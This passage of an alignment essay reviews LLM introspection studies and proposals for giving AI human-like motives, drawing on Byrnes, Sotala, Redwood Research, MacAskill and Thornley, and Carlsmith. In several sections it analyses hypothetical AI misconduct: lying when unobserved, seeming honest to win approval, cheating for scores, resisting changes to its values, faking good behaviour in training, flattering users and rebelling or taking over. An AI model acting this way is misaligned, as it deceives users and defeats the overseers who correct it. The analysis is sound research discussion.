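Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were detecting only that something was odd. They ran a similar test on open models and added trials in which they left the internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had seemed to detect injected thoughts often reported one in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient,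 not that models lack it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

Even an accurate report may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. A fully trained model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. A simple statistical classifier identified the sentence from the model's internal activity 99.1 per cent of the time, and 98.3 per cent early in training, when the model itself did no better than chance. The disturbance was so easy to detect that a model could learn to report it without being able to report anything else about its workings.

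Other researchers are more optimistic. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found internal components that affect whether and where a model reports a disturbance, and interprets them as a system for monitoring internal states. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states mixed. It reports that one model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also reports that some models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

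Most of these experiments test whether a model can detect something a researcher has done to it, not whether it can identify why it recommended one flat over another. The experiments with random preferences come closer to testing that. They show that models can sometimes describe what guides their choices, at least when those choices depend on a short list of weights and the training has been long enough.

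### What behaviour can correct

If people's explanations of themselves are partly wrong, a language model may learn the errors along with the truth. More explanations won't correct a mistake that people share, because shared mistakes don't cancel out. For example, a model could learn from millions of people's accounts that they value patience in a partner more than sex appeal. Its training text also includes work by psychologists who found otherwise, so it won't necessarily repeat what most people say. Researchers would have to test which view its advice reflects.

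A model may also apply human explanations to its own behaviour, where they might not hold. People in the photograph experiment gave reasons for choices they had never made, and listeners couldn't tell these from genuine reasons. Human judges might likewise reward a model for an explanation that sounds right, regardless of what led to its answer, and training on their judgements could make the problem worse.

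Records of behaviour can correct some of these errors. The Californian electricity meters revealed an influence that residents had underrated, and the snacks people took in Amsterdam showed how far their choices on the day differed from their advance orders. Such corrections are most reliable when researchers change one circumstance and keep the rest the same. A machine that only collected meter readings might detect that neighbours save energy together, but not whether they influence each other or simply have similar houses.

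Behaviour can't show which wants a machine ought to serve. We can't tell from the office worker's chocolate whether he regards it as a treat or a lapse, or from an angry reply whether its writer is glad to have seen the post. It can help to let people choose in advance what they will face, as the Chicago fundraisers did with their "Do Not Disturb" box. A woman who ticks the box tells them more about what she wants than she would by donating at the door. But people can do this only for situations they foresee, and a man who has never held power may see no reason to ask for limits on how he would use it.

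## Designing an AI's motives on a human model

If programmers can't work out what people want by watching them or reading what they write, they might instead try to reproduce the drives that give people wants. Steven Byrnes has worked on this idea for years. He has in mind a future machine that learns the way he thinks the human brain does and could match people at almost any intellectual task, which would make it an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a scenario in which a team has built a powerful AGI that doesn't care about people, and the programmers want to know what new reward function to give it.

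Byrnes starts from humans because some of them do things that make the future better, so a machine sufficiently like them could too. He adds that if no human can, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds. The argument holds even if only a few such people exist. But an engineer who wants to copy them has to know what makes them good, and asking them may not be enough to find out.

### Rewards that train wants

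In Byrnes's account, people are born with a reward function and learn most of their wants. Eating when hungry feels good from birth. A child whose parents delight in her drawings may come to want to draw, and later to be an artist, although no gene specifies art.

He proposes four social rewards, which depend on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about her.

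| | When I think about how someone feels | When that person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good if they think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: it feels good to annoy them |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AGI, for example by permanently fixing the setting at "friend". The machine could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. However, he thinks people understand others' emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine incapable of spite might misunderstand spiteful people. One commenter on his post doubted that programmers could separate the two rows, because the processes that produce friendship probably also produce enmity.

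Byrnes calls the brain circuit behind these rewards "putative". He worked out what it might be like from general principles about brains and learning, and considered how much of everyday life it would explain. The fundraising experiment near Chicago and the games with a real audience are good evidence that people care what others think of them, but they aren't evidence that this concern is inborn, since children could also learn to value approval because approving adults feed and comfort them. Byrnes believes that one mechanism produces the wish to be liked, the habit of following norms and pride in one's own character, but these findings don't show that either.

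An engineer could build approval reward into a machine even if humans don't have it. But the main reason to expect good results is that approval reward supposedly makes people decent. If human decency depends on something else, such as spending years small and dependent on others, a machine with the same reward could turn out quite differently.

### Why people disown some of their desires

A man trying to quit smoking may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one. He will probably say the second desire is really his and the first is only an urge. Byrnes thinks rewards trained both. In the case of the second, approval reward makes it pleasant for the man to imagine people he admires thinking well of him for quitting, even when none of them is there. Over time he comes to take pride in being someone who doesn't smoke. He regards the desires that fit this self-image as his own and disowns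 those that would embarrass him.

Byrnes describes six intuitions that he thinks mislead people about AI, and one is that endorsed desires and mere urges have different sources. A machine without approval reward might not be ashamed of wanting to deceive its users. If deception got it what it wanted, it would have no reason to wish that it wanted something else. Someone who discovers the machine's desire to deceive may still hope that it is ashamed and would welcome help, as the smoker would.

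Another of the six is the intuition that it is normal and healthy for values to change. A student who loves parties isn't usually upset by the thought that at forty she may care more about her garden. But a machine that wanted only to bring about a particular future would have a reason to prevent any change to its values, because a later version with different values would stop working towards that future. On Byrnes's account, people are more relaxed about their values changing because much of what they want is to be someone they and their friends can be proud of, and there are many ways to be that. Engineers who expect a machine to accept correction as readily as people accept changes in their own values may be relying on a drive the machine doesn't have.

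Both warnings are about machines that get their motives mainly from rewards. They apply less clearly to language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes to shame and growing up. The warnings don't depend on the details of Byrnes's circuit. Even if people learn to want approval instead of being born wanting it, they could still wrongly assume that every intelligent being wants it.

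### Why sympathy is not enough

A machine with only sympathy reward would want people to feel pleasure rather than pain, and might decide to strap everyone to a table and give them a heroin drip. In his notes, Byrnes relies on approval reward to prevent this. A person who takes pride in being considerate respects other people's wishes even when she thinks she knows what would make them happier.

He worries that sympathy could still lead a machine that always obeyed social norms to shift those norms gradually until people accepted the drip. He replies that a machine with foresight would notice where its actions were leading, and would object if it was proud of respecting people. He also argues that a safe balance must exist. Extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so at some strength in between it should matter without taking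 over. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength. The argument works only if behaviour changes gradually as sympathy gets stronger. If the machine went straight from ignoring suffering to drugging everyone, no safe range would exist.

An AI with human-like sympathy would also need to feel it for the right things. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for things like faces and human speech, and that learning determines how far their sympathy extends beyond other people, so that some care about flies and others don't. A machine might end up as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He adds that people decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with somebody, partly based on which feels better. The participants who declined to find out how their choice affected a stranger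 may have been doing something like this. A machine that copied human sympathy faithfully could therefore also avoid empathising when it would feel bad.

The design assumes that pride restrains sympathy in people, and that the same two rewards would have this effect in a machine. If that is wrong, the machine could force happiness on people who have refused it. Programmers could look for this failure in small simulated worlds by training agents with different mixtures of the two rewards and letting some simulated people turn down a pleasure. It would be a clear warning if an agent overrode the refusal, but less informative if the agent respected it, because it might only have lacked the means to override it.

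### Copying one kind of person

Byrnes tentatively favours what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything people have written, try to work out what they should do about dangerous AI, and tell them its conclusions even if people disliked them, but it would leave the decisions to people. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the alternatives are worse.

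One alternative is a machine that simply wants to be a helpful assistant. If it wants people's immediate approval, it will flatter them, and if it wants their eventual approval, it may manipulate them until they give it. Even a machine that was proud of being helpful might flatter people, because most of us don't find it helpful when someone keeps arguing after we suggest agreeing to disagree.

To build a machine that is proud of its honesty, programmers need to know how people come to be proud of anything. Byrnes describes two routes, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admired were keen on it, which Byrnes calls the "person-first" route. Or he may have taken the "desire-first" route, loving the taste from the beginning, finding other enthusiasts exciting, coming to admire them, and growing proud of being the kind of person they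 would admire.

The person-first route is risky in a machine. Suppose programmers make it want the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh approves of honesty, but he reacts to whether the machine *seems* honest. It seems honest every time it earns his approval, but only some of those times is it actually honest. Byrnes therefore expects it to learn to seem honest first.

He therefore prefers the desire-first route. The machine would dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things. This alone wouldn't make it honest, because every capable planner benefits from understanding the world. But if it also had human-like social rewards, it might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in sharing what it had worked out, much as Bob takes pride in his knowledge of wine.

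Byrnes is unsure how this last step works. He used to think it involved an enthusiast mistakenly assuming that other people enjoy his subject as much as he does. An intelligent machine would soon correct that belief, and might then lose its pride too. He now suspects that thoughts about one's own pleasure affect thoughts about other people's pleasure without any false belief, which would make the pride more stable. He calls the scheme convoluted and says nobody would have thought of it without human examples to study.

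His main human example is himself. He attributes his scrupulous honesty and his urge to share ideas to the desire-first route, and concedes that he may like the plan partly because the temperament is familiar. He thinks many others who do good work on AI safety are similar. But it is hard for anyone, including him, to observe how he came to be honest, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect him to offer a plausible theory instead.

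### What if the nerd wants status?

A commenter on the post made the related objection that if the design is based on truth-seeking people, it matters what really motivates them. The commenter suspected that people choose which of countless subjects to investigate or argue about by unconsciously calculating what will bring them status. A machine without that motive would need another way to choose. If it copied the motive, it might care more about winning admiration than about being right.

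Byrnes replied that he and the commenter presumably care about the long-term future, enjoy figuring things out, and have principles they are proud of, and that the machine could likewise have several kinds of motive. He agreed that status matters to people, sometimes a great deal, but doubted that it could be an innate goal, because it is too abstract for genes to specify. In his model, approval reward directly produces the wish for status and credit, the habit of following norms, and pride in oneself. People sometimes stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them, and he thinks pride explains this better than a secret plan to win status.

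Byrnes also rejected the theory that evolution made people deceive themselves about such motives. Hanson and Simler argue that our ignorance of what laughter is for needs a special explanation, because we know why we flinch. Byrnes answered that people start out ignorant of everything, and that the purpose of laughter is harder to work out than the purpose of flinching, so no further explanation is needed. This resembles the argument that insight brought no benefit, but it is simpler because evolution doesn't have to favour ignorance if people start out with it.

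He went further and argued that evolution *couldn't* have made people confused specifically about laughter. He compared it to asking a programmer to edit an image classifier's training code so that the classifier ends up confused specifically about the shape of a Toyota Camry's tyres. The programmer controls how the system learns but can't choose one fact for it to get wrong. In his view, genes have the same limitation. Turner makes a similar argument about the fear of death.

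However, a general bias could produce self-deception without any such precision, and Byrnes accepts that ordinary motivated reasoning is real and important. Approval reward might even cause it. For example, a researcher's friends might admire people who love the truth and look down on people who chase status. If it feels good to imagine their approval, "I wrote this because it is true" will be a more pleasant thought than "I wrote this to impress them", and she may come to believe it whatever her real reason was. Her error would be the flattering kind that Trivers's theory predicts, even if her genes encoded nothing specific about status.

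The dispute over self-deception matters because it affects how far designers can trust what people say about their own motives. Byrnes points out that, without self-deception as an explanation, it is harder to dismiss a person who says she isn't trying to impress anybody. But if his own theory gives her a reason to deceive herself, her word is weaker evidence. Designers who believed her could give a machine the drives they thought had made her honest and leave out the drives that actually made her honest.

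Researchers could test this on people before anyone relies on it in a machine. They could recruit people known for correcting errors even when it hurt them, give them documents containing mistakes, and randomly vary whether their corrections would carry their names. They could also vary whether the subject was fashionable. If people corrected just as many mistakes anonymously and in obscure subjects, they would probably care about accuracy for its own sake. If they corrected far fewer, that would support the commenter. Pride could keep someone correcting mistakes anonymously, so the experiment would distinguish a wish for credit from other motives better than it would distinguish pride from love of truth.

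Byrnes plans a broader investigation to explain differences in personality by inborn drives that are stronger in some people than in others. He then wants to use the results to choose drives for a machine. The investigation should show whether other people with his temperament share the drives he thinks produced it. But much personality research relies on questionnaires, and people may describe their own motives in flattering terms.

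### Honesty without the risk of exposure

Byrnes writes in his notes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. Even if he is right that his honesty comes from this, it has only had to work in a person with ordinary power. A machine much cleverer than people could plan lies that nobody would ever detect. If only the fear of exposure had kept it honest, it would then start lying.

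Suppose a lie brings a machine a benefit of 10, and exposure causes shame worth −100. A machine that feels only this shame still gains 10 from a lie nobody discovers. If it also loses 15 in pride whenever it lies, the same lie leaves it 5 worse off.

| Chance of exposure | Cost of lying, shame only | Cost of lying, shame and pride |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 35 |
| 5% | 5 | 20 |
| 0% | 0 | 15 |

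The first machine is honest only in the top row, while the second is honest in all three, so the second machine's honesty doesn't depend on anyone's ability to catch it. But if the lie were worth 50, both machines would lie in every row. Power tends to raise the rewards for cheating and lower the risk, as it did for the leaders in the Swiss experiment, so the machine's pride would have to be strong enough to resist temptations far greater than any that people face.

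Byrnes argues that his own honesty is mostly of the second kind. He hates the idea of being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't mind much, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing in public, so he can't simply be afraid of disapproval. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose opinions they can't manipulate. A commenter replied that someone who disagrees in public may feel sure he is right and expect everyone to agree with him eventually.

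Byrnes is less sure that pride can survive without occasional reminders from real people. He considers the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and offers Lee Kuan Yew as a possible counterexample, since he thinks Lee stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power in Singapore. One leader isn't enough to settle the question, and Lee's power had limits. In the discussion of status, Byrnes also said that he wouldn't want to be a benevolent dictator even if he could, because the responsibility sounds terrifying. He may be right about himself, but Yudkowsky's reformer could have said the same before he took over from the chief, and people are poor at predicting what they will want in a state they haven't experienced.

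A machine could get its reminders from continued human feedback, but Byrnes sees a dilemma. If people keep correcting its reactions as the world changes, it may eventually reach situations where their labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop, what it learned earlier may come to mean something different as its understanding grows. He leans towards continuing, because human societies already do this.

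Modelling an AI's motives on a human's requires that some people are honest for reasons that don't weaken as they gain power. If no one is, a machine modelled on the most honest person alive could behave perfectly through years of testing, then change once people could no longer control it. Researchers could give a machine chances to lie for gain in a sealed environment, varying the risk of exposure and the reward separately. The results would be most informative if researchers compared them with predictions the machine had already made about its own behaviour. They would still have to convince the machine that nobody was watching, which becomes harder as it gets cleverer.

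### Kindness as a by-product of understanding

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, proposes a simpler source of kindness in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*. He suggests that in almost any social situation, people work out how to behave by constantly simulating the others present, along with absent people whose opinions they have absorbed. He also suggests that once someone is simulating a stranger's wishes, it often feels good to fulfil them. For example, a man who sees a woman approaching with her arms full will hold the door open and enjoy doing it. Sotala points to the popularity of dance as a sign that people enjoy wordless coordination for its own sake.

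Byrnes argues that a machine could understand people perfectly without caring about them, so programmers must add a reward that makes it care. Sotala suggests that the ability to simulate people may already bring some of the caring with it. If so, ordinary commercial progress might also make AI systems kinder, because companies want systems that follow instructions well, which requires modeling what people want.

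But people use this ability against one another. A good swindler has to imagine what his victim hopes for and fears, and a poker player who sees that her opponent wants to win doesn't feel moved to let him. Sotala can reply that other motives outweigh the pleasure of fulfilling preferences in these cases, since he claims only that the drive is often present, sometimes weakly. But then the hypothesis gives little reassurance about a machine with strong aims of its own.

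Commenters on Sotala's post disagreed about whether people can find the source of kindness by introspection. The man at the door can notice that he pictured the woman's difficulty and that helping her felt good. But he can't tell whether picturing her difficulty produced the pleasure by itself or triggered a separate drive of the kind Byrnes describes, because both would feel the same. He also can't tell whether he enjoys helping because his parents praised him for it when he was two. Carruthers would say that even his sense that he helped for her sake is an interpretation.

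The hypothesis should be easier to test on machines than on people. Researchers could train a series of models to predict people's preferences with increasing accuracy, without rewarding any of them for being helpful, and then have each model choose between its own assigned goal and a stranger's wish. If Sotala is right, the better predictors should give up more of their goal for the stranger. If they only became better at persuading the stranger to help them, understanding people would not have made them kinder, and engineers who had counted on that would have built a more effective manipulator. Researchers would need to choose the training data carefully, because a model that learns from human writing may imitate kindness it has read about.

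Child development complicates any plan to raise an AI to be kind. Children learn a great deal from the people who care for them, but a compliant toddler may suddenly start saying no to everything. Some writers suspect that evolved drives towards independence cause this, and hope that an AI could do without those drives. If so, the best model for an AI's motives would be a human without some of the usual drives. It isn't obvious which drives are safe to remove, since a child who never said no might also never learn to object when her parents were wrong.

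### Giving an AI what it wants

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that developers could satisfy some of an AI's unwanted preferences, those that are easy to satisfy, instead of removing them. Feeding a hungry man similarly gives him much less reason to steal bread. If training has accidentally left a model wanting high scores, it may cheat to get them when its developers refuse. If they give it high scores freely for as long as it behaves, it has less to gain by working against them.

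The proposal depends on the unwanted motive behaving like hunger, which weakens after eating. Even hunger doesn't always weaken, as the starved men in Minnesota found, and a desire for wealth or admiration may be even harder to satisfy. If a model's motive is to get the highest possible score, not just a high one, no gift will satisfy it, and a generous developer may only be giving it more resources. Researchers could test whether a motive can be satisfied by giving a model increasing amounts of what it seeks and recording how much risk it will take to get more. If the motive can be satisfied, that risk should fall towards zero.

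A commenter on Byrnes's notes recommended a report with a similar idea, *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The report proposes training AIs to prefer a small certain gain to a gamble on a vast one. Such an AI might accept modest payment for honest work instead of risking everything on a rebellion.

Byrnes replied with an example in which a company asks a risk-averse machine how to stop a rival from building an AI that will destroy everyone, and pays it $500 if its advice sounds good. The machine has three options. Suppose, for illustration, that it values ruling the universe at 1, surviving with $500 at 0.99, getting $500 but then being destroyed by the rival's AI at 0.9, and being destroyed with nothing at 0. The chance that people accept honest advice is *x*.

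| Option | What happens | Average value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 50% chance that it rules the universe, 50% that it is destroyed with nothing | 0.5 |
| Give pleasing but useless advice | It gets $500 and is later destroyed | 0.9 |
| Give honest advice | It gets $500 and survives if people accept the advice, and is otherwise destroyed with nothing | 0.99*x* |

The $500 stops the machine from rebelling, because it prefers 0.9 to 0.5, but the payment also makes flattery attractive. Honest advice is then the best option only if people are more than about 91 per cent likely to accept it. If the machine valued the $500 less, flattery would lose its appeal, but honest advice would still beat rebellion only if the chance of acceptance were above about 51 per cent. Byrnes doubts that people would accept a correct but unwelcome plan that often.

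The commenter conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, but answered that people could let a trusted machine carry out its plans without approving each one, which would bring *x* close to 100 per cent. Byrnes objected that a machine with that much freedom could also take whatever it wanted without risk, so people's payments would no longer influence it. The commenter disagreed, because he thought this kind of risk-averse machine would value a small extra payment just as much however rich it became, and they didn't settle the dispute.

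Each proposal gives a machine one convenient human trait, either being content with enough or disliking risk. Neither requires the machine to be kind, so both are less vulnerable to mistakes about where human kindness comes from. But the comparison with hunger could mislead designers about what happens when circumstances change, because a man's honesty about bread while he is fed does not show whether he would be honest about anything else.

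### How human safe motives must be

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, very roughly, that current methods will give superintelligent machines alien motives, and that this will lead to human extinction. The history of human drives makes the first claim plausible. Selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures that enjoy sugar and use contraception, so training a machine to be helpful might likewise produce one that wants things that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. Extinction could follow because a machine powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted would probably have no use for people, unless it happened to want them to fare well.

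The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that extinction doesn't logically follow. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that a machine's motives needn't be especially human, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the machine gets an opportunity to go rogue. It might have something like virtues or rules that forbid certain acts, even if the concepts behind them would seem odd to us.

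An alien motive can keep an AI from doing harm as long as the circumstances it depends on last. A locksmith who stays out of his neighbours' houses only because he hates carpets is as safe to them as one who stays out from compassion, until someone puts in wooden floors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to meet many situations in which its reasons for restraint no longer apply, because it will create new situations itself. Carlsmith's condition covers only the opportunities a machine actually meets, so developers can help satisfy it by limiting those opportunities as well as by improving the machine's motives.

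The risk that a machine goes rogue depends heavily on how many opportunities it has. If it has 1,000 chances and independently takes each with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that it never goes rogue is only about 37 per cent. With ten chances, it is 99 per cent. Cutting the probability to one in 100,000 would also make it 99 per cent with 1,000 chances. Real opportunities wouldn't be independent, since the same hidden flaw could affect many of them. If the machine is capable of taking over, one failure may be enough for it to do so.

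Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument leaves some standard worries unanswered. A machine with long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its rules happen not to forbid. Byrnes fears that a wish for universal bliss could get around a respect for norms in the same way. A machine might also behave well during training only to keep its developers from changing it.

Carlsmith's approach relies on fewer beliefs about human motives than the others, since it doesn't require anyone to know why people are kind. But testers still have to decide which situations are dangerous enough to test. If they imagine what would tempt a person, they may check for greed, revenge and ambition and never think of the machine's equivalent of a wooden floor. Instinct blindness would do the most harm at this step. The need to choose the right tests is also a reason to prefer human-like motives, since strange ones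 are harder to predict, as Carlsmith himself points out.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the comparison with evolution. If training shapes a machine's motives much more precisely than selection shaped ours, because developers can inspect the results and correct them, then the mismatch between what selection favoured and what humans want exaggerates the danger. Developers could investigate both views by giving small models odd motives that lead to good behaviour in training, then exposing them to new kinds of temptation. If the models usually still behaved well, Carlsmith's condition would look achievable. If they usually didn't, human-like motives would look more valuable, provided that models trained to have those motives resisted the same temptations better.
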